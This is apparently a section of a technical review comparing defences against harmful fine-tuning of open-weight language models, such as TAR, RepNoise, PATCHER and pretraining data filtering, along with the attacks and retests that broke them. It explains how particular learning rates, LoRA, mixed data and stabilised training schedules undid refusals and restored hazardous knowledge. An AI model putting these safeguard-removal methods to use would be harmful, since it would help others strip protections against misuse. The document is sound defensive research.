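Biology seems to be one of the easier subjects to divide. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, models trained without medical tokens did slightly worse on biology questions, which are close to medicine, and no worse on other sciences or the humanities. Dangerous biology also depends heavily on particular facts, such as which strain to use or how to keep it alive. Most users never need these facts, and knowing how to write an essay or a computer program doesn't reveal them.

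The evidence for this is indirect, because Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities and used medicine as a stand-in. They also say filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both helpful and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous, and both would grow cells and troubleshoot failed experiments in much the same way.

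Offensive hacking looks harder to separate because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, although Rathi and Radford did not test this. An attacker breaking into a program and a programmer fixing it both read the code, work out what happens with unexpected input, and find cases that the original programmer overlooked. A public security patch shows other programmers what to repair and attackers where unpatched copies are weak. Removing all the text that teaches these skills would make a model much less useful for programming.

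A narrower filter could remove only malware and published instructions for attacks. The model would still be a capable programmer, so the attacker could teach it the rest with comparatively little text. The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming therefore makes a narrow filter less effective, and it also makes a wide one more harmful to legitimate users. Hacking differs from biology in degree, since it also involves facts that can be separated out, such as the details of a flaw that few people know about.

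### Who would want which

A developer that releases weights so that others can adapt them has good reason to prefer a domain-specific defence, because a general one would defeat much of the purpose of the release. Other developers may want to block all fine-tuning, because they want people to use their model but pay for any adaptation. Wang and colleagues give this as one motive for their work, along with the damage to a developer's reputation when somebody retrains its model for harmful use.

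A company that keeps its weights private but fears theft could lock the copies that answer customers' requests against fine-tuning, since those copies don't need further training, and keep a trainable copy on fewer, better-guarded machines. The lock would not help if a thief reached the trainable copy. Even a locked copy would still contain all the model's existing knowledge, so the lock would help most against someone who wanted to train the model on something new.

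Such a company could also follow a suggestion by Rathi and Radford and offer the public a filtered model while giving trusted users a fully capable one. They expect that a developer could teach the filtered model the missing dual-use material fairly efficiently, but that an adversary would find this quite expensive. Both would start from the same weights, however, so any difference in cost has to come from their data, hardware and skill, all of which a state-level group may have.

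## Experiments on training a model to resist one domain

In most domain-specific defences, the defender trains a finished model a little further, looking for weights that make later training on hazardous material ineffective. Researchers have tested these defences almost entirely against attacks that cost at most a few dollars in computing time, and another group that repeated the best-known experiments found smaller effects.

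### Self-destructing models and RepNoise

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed an early version of the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They worked with BERT-style models, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words instead of writing continuous text. Their method used meta-learning, which here means choosing a model's starting weights based on how it will behave after further training. A program simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on a harmful task, and the defender adjusts the starting weights to keep the attacker's error as high as possible.

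In 2024, Rosati's group proposed representation noising (RepNoise), the defence it had tested before the LessWrong exchange. RepNoise changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text. It trains the model so that its representations of harmful questions and answers move towards random noise and should contain nothing an attacker can use. The training doesn't simulate an attacker. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) recount the group's main result in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*: after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions. Rosati's group acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence.

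### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended training against a simulated attacker to modern chat models. They applied their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and made separate versions for biology, chemistry and hacking. They assumed that the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, which excludes the state-level group.

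TAR has two phases. The first makes the knowledge hard to reach by tying the representation of each token in a hazardous text to a fixed random vector. Tamirisa and colleagues measure the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of expert biology related to weapons, which doesn't ask for hazardous knowledge directly. Guessing scores 25%. After the first phase the model scored 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised its score to 61.6% on average, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%.

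The second phase is meant to make the result last. It repeats these steps 750 times:

1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
2. At intervals along that run, the program tests the attacked copy on other hazardous text and works out which change in the weights would make the copy do worse.
3. The program also runs ordinary text through the unattacked model and works out which change would preserve its ability.
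4. In the outer loop, it applies a weighted sum of the two changes to the unattacked weights and throws the attacked copy away.

If w stands for the weights, the defender is looking for the w that minimizes

λ₁ × L_resist(attack(w)) + λ₂ × L_keep(w).

L_resist is low when the simulated attack has failed, and L_keep is low when the model still works normally. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative weights, which were 4 to 1 for biology.

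TAR approximates the change in step 2 by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, and applies the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the starting weights. Calculating the change exactly would require tracking how all 64 of the attacker's updates depend on the starting weights, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters.

The choice of L_resist mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had maximized the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, but the error then fell again. They had more success maximizing the attacked copy's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. High entropy makes the copy guess at random, and eventually it did so throughout the 64-step run.

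L_keep combines the ordinary error in predicting harmless text with the squared distance between the model's internal representations of that text and those it had before the second phase. Penalizing this distance discourages the model from reorganizing how it processes everything else.

### Results against 26 attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version against 26 simulated attackers and the other two against 24. By default, each attack ran for 500 steps, about eight times as long as those in training. The attackers differed in data, training algorithm, learning rate and batch size, and in whether they used LoRA. The table gives percentage scores averaged over all attacks. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, without the subjects close to the blocked domain.

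| Blocked domain | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Biology is the most informative row because the undefended model had the most knowledge there, so an attacker had the most to recover. With the best of the earlier methods in the comparison, the model's score rose to 61.3% after the same attacks.

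An average can hide successful attacks, though, and an attacker needs only one. The mean would also be 35% if three quarters of the attacks left the model at 27% and the rest brought it to 60%. Tamirisa and colleagues do report uneven resistance to LoRA and to some learning rates that they had not used in training. Their 26 attackers were also quite similar, since 20 trained on the same collection of biology text that the defender had used and only two trained on hazardous text that was new to the defence.

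Ordinary ability fell substantially. The biology version lost 12.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Guessing also scores 25% on MMLU, so the loss was about 30% of the model's above-chance score. A lighter setting of λ₁ kept general knowledge at 62.5%, but the score after attacks rose to 39.9%.

Where TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model also did badly on general knowledge, so the attacker was left with a broken model. Tamirisa and colleagues don't count this against the defence, because keeping the model useful is up to the attacker. But honest users could also damage their own copy if hazardous text slips into their data. In a small test, fine-tuning on harmless economics texts worked normally, raising economics scores by five points and WMDP-Bio scores by only two. This is some evidence of trainability, one of the immunization conditions, although economics is very different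 from biology.

TAR did much worse at protecting refusals than at blocking knowledge. After both models were fine-tuned on harmful conversations, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any fine-tuning, attempts succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%).

### What happened when another group repeated the tests

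An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attackers. The later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Between the two versions, Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google re-examined RepNoise and TAR using the models that their developers had released. They tested only fine-tuning attacks, the only kind that either defence was claimed to resist.

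They first reran the original attacks with the original code, changing only the random order of the training data. For RepNoise, at two of the three learning rates in the original test, the worst of five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, each of three attacks from the original paper raised the score on WMDP-Bio above 60% in at least one of five runs, although the paper had reported two of those attacks as complete failures. The published numbers were within the range of the new runs but happened to fall in the part that made the defenses look strong.

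If one run in five succeeds, an attacker can expect to pay for five runs, so the defense multiplies a very small cost by five. The experiment's five runs are too few to estimate the success rate properly.

Other small changes had larger effects. With a standard training program in place of the developers' own, RepNoise gave no visible protection, and attacks on TAR became more reliable. A modest change to the training schedule made attacks on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues found that TAR produced enormous gradients during the attacker's first few updates, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. Ordinary measures to keep training stable prevented this, and the attack then went smoothly. Much of TAR's apparent resistance therefore seems to have come from this early instability.

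The first released version of TAR had a simpler flaw that appeared without any fine-tuning. It scored near chance on WMDP-Bio in the original test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the format the chat model expects and read its answers in full. A second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Tamirisa and colleagues found two errors of their own. Some of the text meant to preserve ordinary ability contained a significant amount of hazardous material, which explained the flaw in the first version. A fault in a software library had also overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data only in orders already used to train the defence. After they corrected both errors, resistance was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks but varied from run to run at 1,000.

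The retests of TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so they don't directly refute the narrower claim about 500 steps. But the extra 500 steps cost an attacker only cents.

### How to state a claim of durability

Qi and colleagues compare a good security claim to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They ask developers of defences to state just as specifically which modifications they defend against, and then to search that whole range for an attack that works. TAR illustrates why they ask for this. The original paper reported that a LoRA attack largely broke the defence, which is a security failure if attackers can use LoRA, but it did not stress this result in its claims.

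Testing the whole range of possible attacks is hard. The 26 biology attacks use four kinds of data, four training algorithms, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes and two ways of updating the weights. That makes 864 combinations, and the tests cover 3% of them. An attacker can also use values outside these options. Repeating each attack with several random seeds multiplies the work. Qi and colleagues recommend working out how a defence stops an attack, because this suggests which tests are most likely to break the defence.

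They also warn against calling a method "unlearning" if it only lowers a test score, and against reporting an average over attacks as if it measured security. They think a more modest aim may still be useful, such as preventing people from accidentally removing a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

### Longer simulated attacks

TAR's developers varied the length of the simulated attack (the inner loop) between 8 and 64 steps, and each increase delayed the point at which a real attack began to succeed. They stopped at 64 to keep the computation manageable, since TAR needs a new simulated attack for every update of the defended weights.

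AntiDote, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025), simulates the attacker differently, by training a second network to produce harmful LoRA weights directly. It alternates between improving that network and training the model to withstand its output. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) counts AntiDote among the defences designed mainly against LoRA and similar methods, and finds that such defences fall short when the attacker updates every weight, but its experiments do not include AntiDote.

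The same paper introduces PATCHER, which makes long simulated attacks affordable by reusing them. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimize

α × L(w + δ) + (1 − α) × L(w),

where L is the error in producing safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The first term asks the model to keep refusing even after someone adds the attacker's change to its weights. The second keeps it refusing as it stands. After 1,000 steps the program simulates a new attack, and it goes through the cycle 15 times. The whole procedure took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long with the two stages running in parallel.

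PATCHER simulates longer attacks than TAR but runs far fewer of them. TAR runs 750 attacks of 64 steps, for a total of 48,000 steps, while PATCHER runs 15 attacks of 300 steps, for a total of 4,500, with much smaller batches. PATCHER therefore uses less total computation for simulated attacks than TAR.

Like TAR, PATCHER replaces the exact gradient with a shortcut. The researchers derive an upper limit on the shortcut's error, as a fraction of the size of the exact gradient, which holds when the simulated attack is no longer than the real one:

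error ≤ η × [M₁ × T_real + M₂ × G × (T_real − T_sim)] + smaller terms.

Here η is the learning rate, and T_real and T_sim are the lengths of the real and the simulated attack in steps. M₁ and M₂ limit how abruptly the gradients of the harmful and the safe error can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when both attacks are equally long. The first term grows with every step the real attacker takes, whatever the defender does. A very long attack therefore pushes the limit above 1, where it no longer guarantees that an update improves the defence.

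### PATCHER's results and their limits

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and tested refusals in general rather than any single body of knowledge. The standard attack fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful samples and 800 samples of school mathematics. After this attack, the model with ordinary safety training complied with an average of 51% of harmful requests across three test sets, compared with 21% for the model with PATCHER. The two other new defences in the comparison did worse than ordinary safety training.

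So did TAR, by a wide margin, but that comparison is not quite fair because the researchers used TAR's recipe for refusals, which was always the weaker part of the method, with smaller batches and a different weighting. On Llama-3-8B, they tested the version TAR's developers had released, and it did better than ordinary safety training on two of the three test sets.

PATCHER's measured advantage over ordinary safety training depends on which language model judges whether answers are harmful. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, PATCHER led by 30 percentage points. When the researchers gave the same job to four other models, those models judged 14% to 22% of answers harmful after ordinary safety training and 10% to 17% after PATCHER. PATCHER still had the lowest rate under every judge, but its lead fell to between 3 and 6 points. A student who labelled 650 answers by hand marked 137 as harmful, close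 to Qwen3-Max's 139, and 108 answers were marked harmful by both. This gives some support to the 30-point estimate, though it rests on one person's labels.

The protection was weaker wherever the attack differed from the simulated ones:

- With harmful examples from one unfamiliar dataset, attacks succeeded on 71% of the requests in AdvBench, the best-known of the three test sets, compared with 76% after ordinary safety training.
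- At the least favourable learning rate, the average success rate over the three sets rose from 21% to 64%.
- The defence weakened steadily as the attacker's dataset grew.
- On Llama-3-8B, the largest model in the study, 56% of AdvBench requests succeeded after the standard attack, compared with 18% on the smallest.

PATCHER's resistance weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. This is the worst sign for a defender worried about well-funded attackers, since they can afford more data. PATCHER held up better when the attacker only trained for longer on the same data.

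The study found no clear loss of ability. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU, above the 35.7% of the model with ordinary safety training. But neither score is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so these small models had little general knowledge to lose. The comparison is also with another safety-trained model, and it doesn't show how much ability a model as capable as the best open ones would lose from the defence.

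### The tested attacks as a share of pretraining

TAR's samples were about 256 tokens long, so its largest 500-step attack, with 128 samples per step, used about 16 million tokens. The early claim of 5,000 steps would come to about 82 million tokens if each batch held 64 samples. PATCHER's standard attack processed 8,000 samples, or about 4 million tokens if each sample had 500. The table compares these totals with the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B.

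| Training run | Tokens | Share of Olmo 3 32B's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| PATCHER, standard attack | about 4 million | 0.00007% |
| TAR, largest 500-step attack | about 16 million | 0.0003% |
| TAR, early claim of 5,000 steps | about 82 million | 0.0015% |
| 1% run | 55 billion | 1% |

The largest of TAR's 500-step attacks is more than 3,000 times smaller than a 1% run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that attack would cost a little over a dollar on an 8-billion-parameter model. Even the withdrawn claim of 5,000 steps would have covered less than one six-hundredth of a 1% run. The models in these experiments had different pretraining totals, but a tenfold difference either way would hardly matter here. These results don't directly show what the community with a million dollars or the state-level group could do, except that both could easily afford the attacks that already succeed.

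### Whether more simulated attacks could close the gap

A defender could try to resist longer attacks by using more computation to simulate them. TAR's 64-step simulations protected the model for about 500 steps, or eight times as long. If this ratio held at any scale, which is a very generous assumption, resisting a fine-tuning run with 1% as many tokens as Olmo 3 32B's pretraining would require simulated attacks of about 7 billion tokens each. Running 750 of them, as TAR does, would take 5.3 trillion tokens, nearly as many as pretraining. Running 15, as PATCHER does, would take about 106 billion, or 2% of pretraining, which a developer could conceivably afford.

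There is little reason to expect the ratio to hold, though. PATCHER improved quickly as its simulated attacks grew from 50 to 300 steps, but gained less and less beyond that. The researchers suspect that extra length stops helping because simulated and real attacks diverge when they use different data. Reusing a simulated attack also adds error, which grows with the attack's length multiplied by the number of times the program reuses it. Finally, a simulated attack of 7 billion tokens needs hazardous text to train on, and the two biology collections that TAR's developers used for this purpose contained roughly 16 million tokens in total.

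Making the simulated attacks more varied has worked better than making them longer, at least against known attacks. An attack that mixed harmless and hazardous text broke earlier versions of TAR and raised the score on WMDP-Bio to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to the simulations, the same attack reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They conclude that defenders can patch specific weaknesses, but they could patch this one only because they found it before release.

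A more basic doubt is whether this kind of training removes the knowledge at all. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model no longer contains some information, training it on data without that information can't bring it back. Both defences failed this test. Fine-tuning on 100 entirely harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's answers to harmful questions. Fine-tuning on biology text whose content TAR was supposed to leave intact largely restored the TAR model's score on WMDP-Bio.

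The TAR result leaves some room for doubt. A language model had sorted the biology text by topic. Text it labelled as cellular biology went into the set that the defence blocks, and everything else went into the set that it leaves intact. The second set may therefore have contained some cellular biology, and related biology could teach a model part of the rest. The RepNoise result leaves less doubt, since 100 harmless examples can't contain the answers to the test questions. But those questions measure the model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge, and willingness is easier to restore.

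TAR's training objective makes the result less surprising. It rewards weights that leave the model guessing at random after a simulated attack, but it doesn't measure whether the knowledge is gone. Weights that make the attacker's first updates explode can satisfy the objective just as well without removing the knowledge, and this appears to be close to what happened. PATCHER tries only to keep the model refusing, not to remove knowledge.

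If these methods mostly hide knowledge, training against more simulated attacks will block the attacks the defender has thought of but leave some knowledge that an attacker could recover another way. The resources an attacker needs then depend mainly on how hard it is to find that other way, which a small experiment can't measure. No experiment of this kind has yet shown that training a finished model can thoroughly erase a domain, though these results don't prove it impossible. A defender who can still choose the pretraining data has a more direct way to make sure the knowledge is absent.

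## Experiments on leaving a domain out of pretraining

Before training a model, a developer can filter its training data to remove documents that teach a hazardous subject. Filtered models have withstood much longer attacks than models defended after training, but those attacks have cost less than $100 each.

### Why missing knowledge costs more to add

If a model's knowledge is only hidden, an attacker just has to undo the hiding. Fine-tuning on a few examples may do that for thousands of facts at once, even if the examples contain none of those facts. If the model never learned the facts, the attacker has to find text that contains them and train the model on enough of it to teach them.

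Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, compared removing a skill from small chess models with never training them on it. The skill was getting a king out of check. They trained some models normally and then removed the skill, for instance by gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse so that the error rises. Other models read the same games, but the training program ignored their errors on replies to check. From the same starting ability, the models never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as the models that had lost it.

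The models also responded differently when training resumed without any practice in answering checks. Within 12 steps, the gradient-ascent models scored between 0.81 and 0.91 on a king-safety scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of the models that had never practised changed by less than 0.03. Harmless training brought back hidden knowledge but not knowledge the models had never learned, which is the pattern Qi and colleagues looked for in RepNoise and TAR.

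The advantage was smaller in a model trained on ordinary web text. For subject-verb agreement, models never trained on the skill needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as those that had it removed, partly because the removal methods had not suppressed the skill as far. Even a 20-fold increase in tokens would raise the cost of a $2 attack to only $40.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried filtering on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and kept about 91% of the documents without further checks. A small classifier identified which of the remaining documents were actually about the blocked subject. The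 classifier used 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model did, and the filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

The strong filter did not use the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms. The weak filter used the classifier only in the final stage of training, where it removed 4.96% of documents instead of the 9.36% it would have removed without the classifier. The researchers trained each filtered model on 550 billion tokens, the same number as the unfiltered one, by repeating some of the remaining text.

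The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on it, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the choices and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. The filtered models showed no clear loss in commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, although they were weaker than other open models of their size and so had less ability to lose.

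The main comparison was between filtering and circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of hazardous text. Before any attack, circuit breaking worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering worked slightly better when the choices were hidden. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text then quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

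### The longest attack as a share of pretraining

The researchers also attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents themselves, for two passes over the collection (305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps). They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the other defences. They averaged the results of four attacks, two with LoRA and two without, all at one learning rate. As with TAR, one of the attacks may have been more successful than the average suggests, and a wider search might have found a stronger one.

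Later researchers disagree about how to read the result. Marosi and Antal describe the models as having resisted the full attack, while Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 305 million tokens as roughly what it took to recover the lost performance. Either way, the attack was small compared with pretraining:

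305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on an H200 GPU, which costs $50 at $5 per hour. The table scales this price to larger runs on the same model.

| Training run on the *Deep Ignorance* model | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest attack tested | 305 million | 0.055% | $50 |
| 1% run | 5.5 billion | 1% | $900 |
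| 10% run | 55 billion | 10% | $9,000 |
| Pretraining | 550 billion | 100% | $90,000 |

The state-level group could train on 18 to 180 times as many tokens as the longest attack used, and nobody has tested whether the filtered models would resist that much training. The model is so small that even the hobbyist could run an attack six times as long as the longest one tested for $300. At that rate, the longest tested attack would cost about $50. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, estimated that thousands of steps would take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost fits their estimate, but the attack would take over an hour on eight GPUs.

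A shortage of text may limit an attacker more than computation does. The hazardous collection held only about 150 million tokens, so a 1% run would repeat it 36 times, and a model usually learns less from repeated text than from new text. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggests that gathering good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That expense would stop the hobbyist but not the community or the state-level group, and much of the text a filter removes is public.

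### Filtering single words instead of documents

A document filter misses a hazardous sentence in an otherwise harmless article, and it discards the harmless parts of the documents it catches. Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering individual medical tokens instead. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. At the largest model size, removal slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

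Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they used representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text towards a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, removal required 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many.

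That last figure is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The experiments differ in subject, filter and measure of success, so they don't directly contradict each other. Medicine also comes up in much ordinary writing, so a document filter probably misses more of it than of the specialised biology in WMDP-Bio. A developer can't assume the tenfold advantage will hold for another subject.

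### Confining a domain to removable weights

Filtering depends on labels, and cheap labels are often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents only by flagging so many others that 56% of those it flags are harmless. They propose training on the hazardous material but confining what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, which the developer can then delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves part of each layer for the unwanted domain and treats the training data in three ways:

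- Text labelled as belonging to the domain updates only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method should tolerate missed labels because even unlabelled text about the domain mostly updates the reserved weights once they specialise in it.

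A test with English and Spanish children's stories supports this. Shilov and colleagues tried to confine Spanish to a removable part of a model with 64 million parameters, while leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak into the rest of the model was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled tokens. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

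They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and measured how much fine-tuning it needed to match an ordinary model's performance on biology.

| Defence | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter removing biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter also removing medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
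| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking was therefore as hard to undo as the stricter filter, and the model kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%, which would be a substantial expense in a large training run. But the developer gets two models from one run, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

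The 92 million tokens equal 2.5% of pretraining. The attacker mixed them with the same amount of other text, so the attack used about 5% of the pretraining compute in total, which is within the state-level group's range. But at the prices used for Olmo 3 32B, it would cost only about 40 cents, because the model is tiny. It matters more whether the attack would still need a large share of pretraining compute on bigger models.

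### How the cost of relearning changes with model size

If relearning always took 0.055% of pretraining, it would cost about $1,200 on Olmo 3 32B and $550,000 on a model that cost $1 billion. If it always took 305 million tokens, it would cost only about $120 on Olmo 3 32B.

Rathi and Radford found that the share falls as models grow from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's lead over unlearning widened as both weakened relative to pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a similar medical experiment. It also tests a stronger defence, which filters documents and, after every 50 pretraining steps, takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical text. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model. The percentages are shares of pretraining tokens, calculated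 from the paper's figure of about 20 per parameter.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 (0.006%) | 160,000 (0.007%) | 390,000 (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 120,000 (0.003%) | 180,000 (0.004%) | 470,000 (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 120,000 (0.001%) | 180,000 (0.002%) | 1,580,000 (0.015%) |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 (0.0005%) | 230,000 (0.001%) | 2,090,000 (0.010%) |

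With document filtering alone, the number of tokens an attack needs hardly changes as models grow, so its share of pretraining falls about twelvefold. Adding gradient ascent keeps that share roughly constant and, in the largest model, requires 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. Even so, the attack on that model would take only about half a minute on one GPU. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, the model's performance on medical questions converged with that of the token-filtered model. The extra protection therefore seems to help less against longer attacks.

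These shares are about 150 to 5,000 times smaller than the 2.5% in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, probably because the attackers had different targets. Shilov and colleagues' attacker had to match a model trained on the same kind of Wikipedia article as the test. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker had to match a model trained on educational web pages at predicting medical papers, and could get partway there by learning how such papers are written. Reaching that target therefore doesn't show that the attacker has recovered all the missing medical knowledge.

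Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They left viral proteins out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost $47 to $79 at 3 billion parameters, far more than at smaller sizes. They report that fine-tuning also grew as a share of pretraining. By the 6 × N × D rule, that share was roughly 0.1% to 0.15% at 150 million parameters, 0.35% at 650 million and 0.25% to 0.4% at 3 billion, so the rise is clear only up to the middle size.

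Part of the disagreement comes from how much data the models were trained on. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, whereas the medical experiments gave larger models more, which makes the same relearning attack a smaller share of pretraining. In both kinds of experiment, the attack cost more in dollars on larger models. Between Glarou and Jaggi's smallest and largest models, the compute needed to undo document filtering rose about 7-fold, while pretraining compute rose about 83-fold.

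Filtering therefore seems to become more effective against an attacker with a fixed budget, like the hobbyist, as models grow. But document filtering seems to become less effective against the state-level group, whose budget rises with the cost of pretraining. These trends come from models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the largest open models.

Marosi and Antal suggest that better models might need less data to relearn a missing skill because, as a model improves on the rest of its data, it learns much of what the skill requires. In their chess and web-text models, the data needed to add the skill fell about tenfold for each step up a logarithmic scale of the odds that an ordinary model performs it correctly.

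They also removed 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. At first, 18% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training on unfiltered data equal to 13% of its earlier training, the figures were 37% and 41%. The further data was ordinary mixed text, and only about 0.2% of it concerned Rust. That Rust text amounted to about 0.03% of the earlier training, so an attacker who trained mostly on Rust might need far less than 13%.

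Rathi and Radford raise the related worry that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Protection could therefore grow with model size at first and then shrink.

### Putting the missing text in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the filtered model, because the prompt can supply the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the abstract, but no defence or combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text in the prompt.

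This works only if the attacker has the right text, which fine-tuning the model to teach it the missing knowledge also requires. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can find the text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that knows a field may use sources better than one that doesn't, as human experts search for information in their field better than novices do. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would still make the model less useful on long, difficult tasks, even to an attacker with good sources.

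The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others, partly because of this weakness. If a model's weights are open, those other defences also have to work after fine-tuning.

### Attitudes and narrow topics

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on attitudes. *Deep Ignorance* tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge. So developers can't rely on removing examples of bad behaviour to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning.

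Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between whole scientific or engineering fields, where filtering has produced more durable safeguards, and niche scientific topics, where it has not. The chess experiments suggest why a narrow gap is hard to maintain. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without checks, then showed them positions with a king in check. These models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models. They were worse at recognising which moves were legal, but had learned most of the rest of how to respond to check from the other games.

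Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that found one data filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They caution that developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much compute they spent on filtering, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the method or its implementation.

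## Defences that depend on a secret or on controlled hardware

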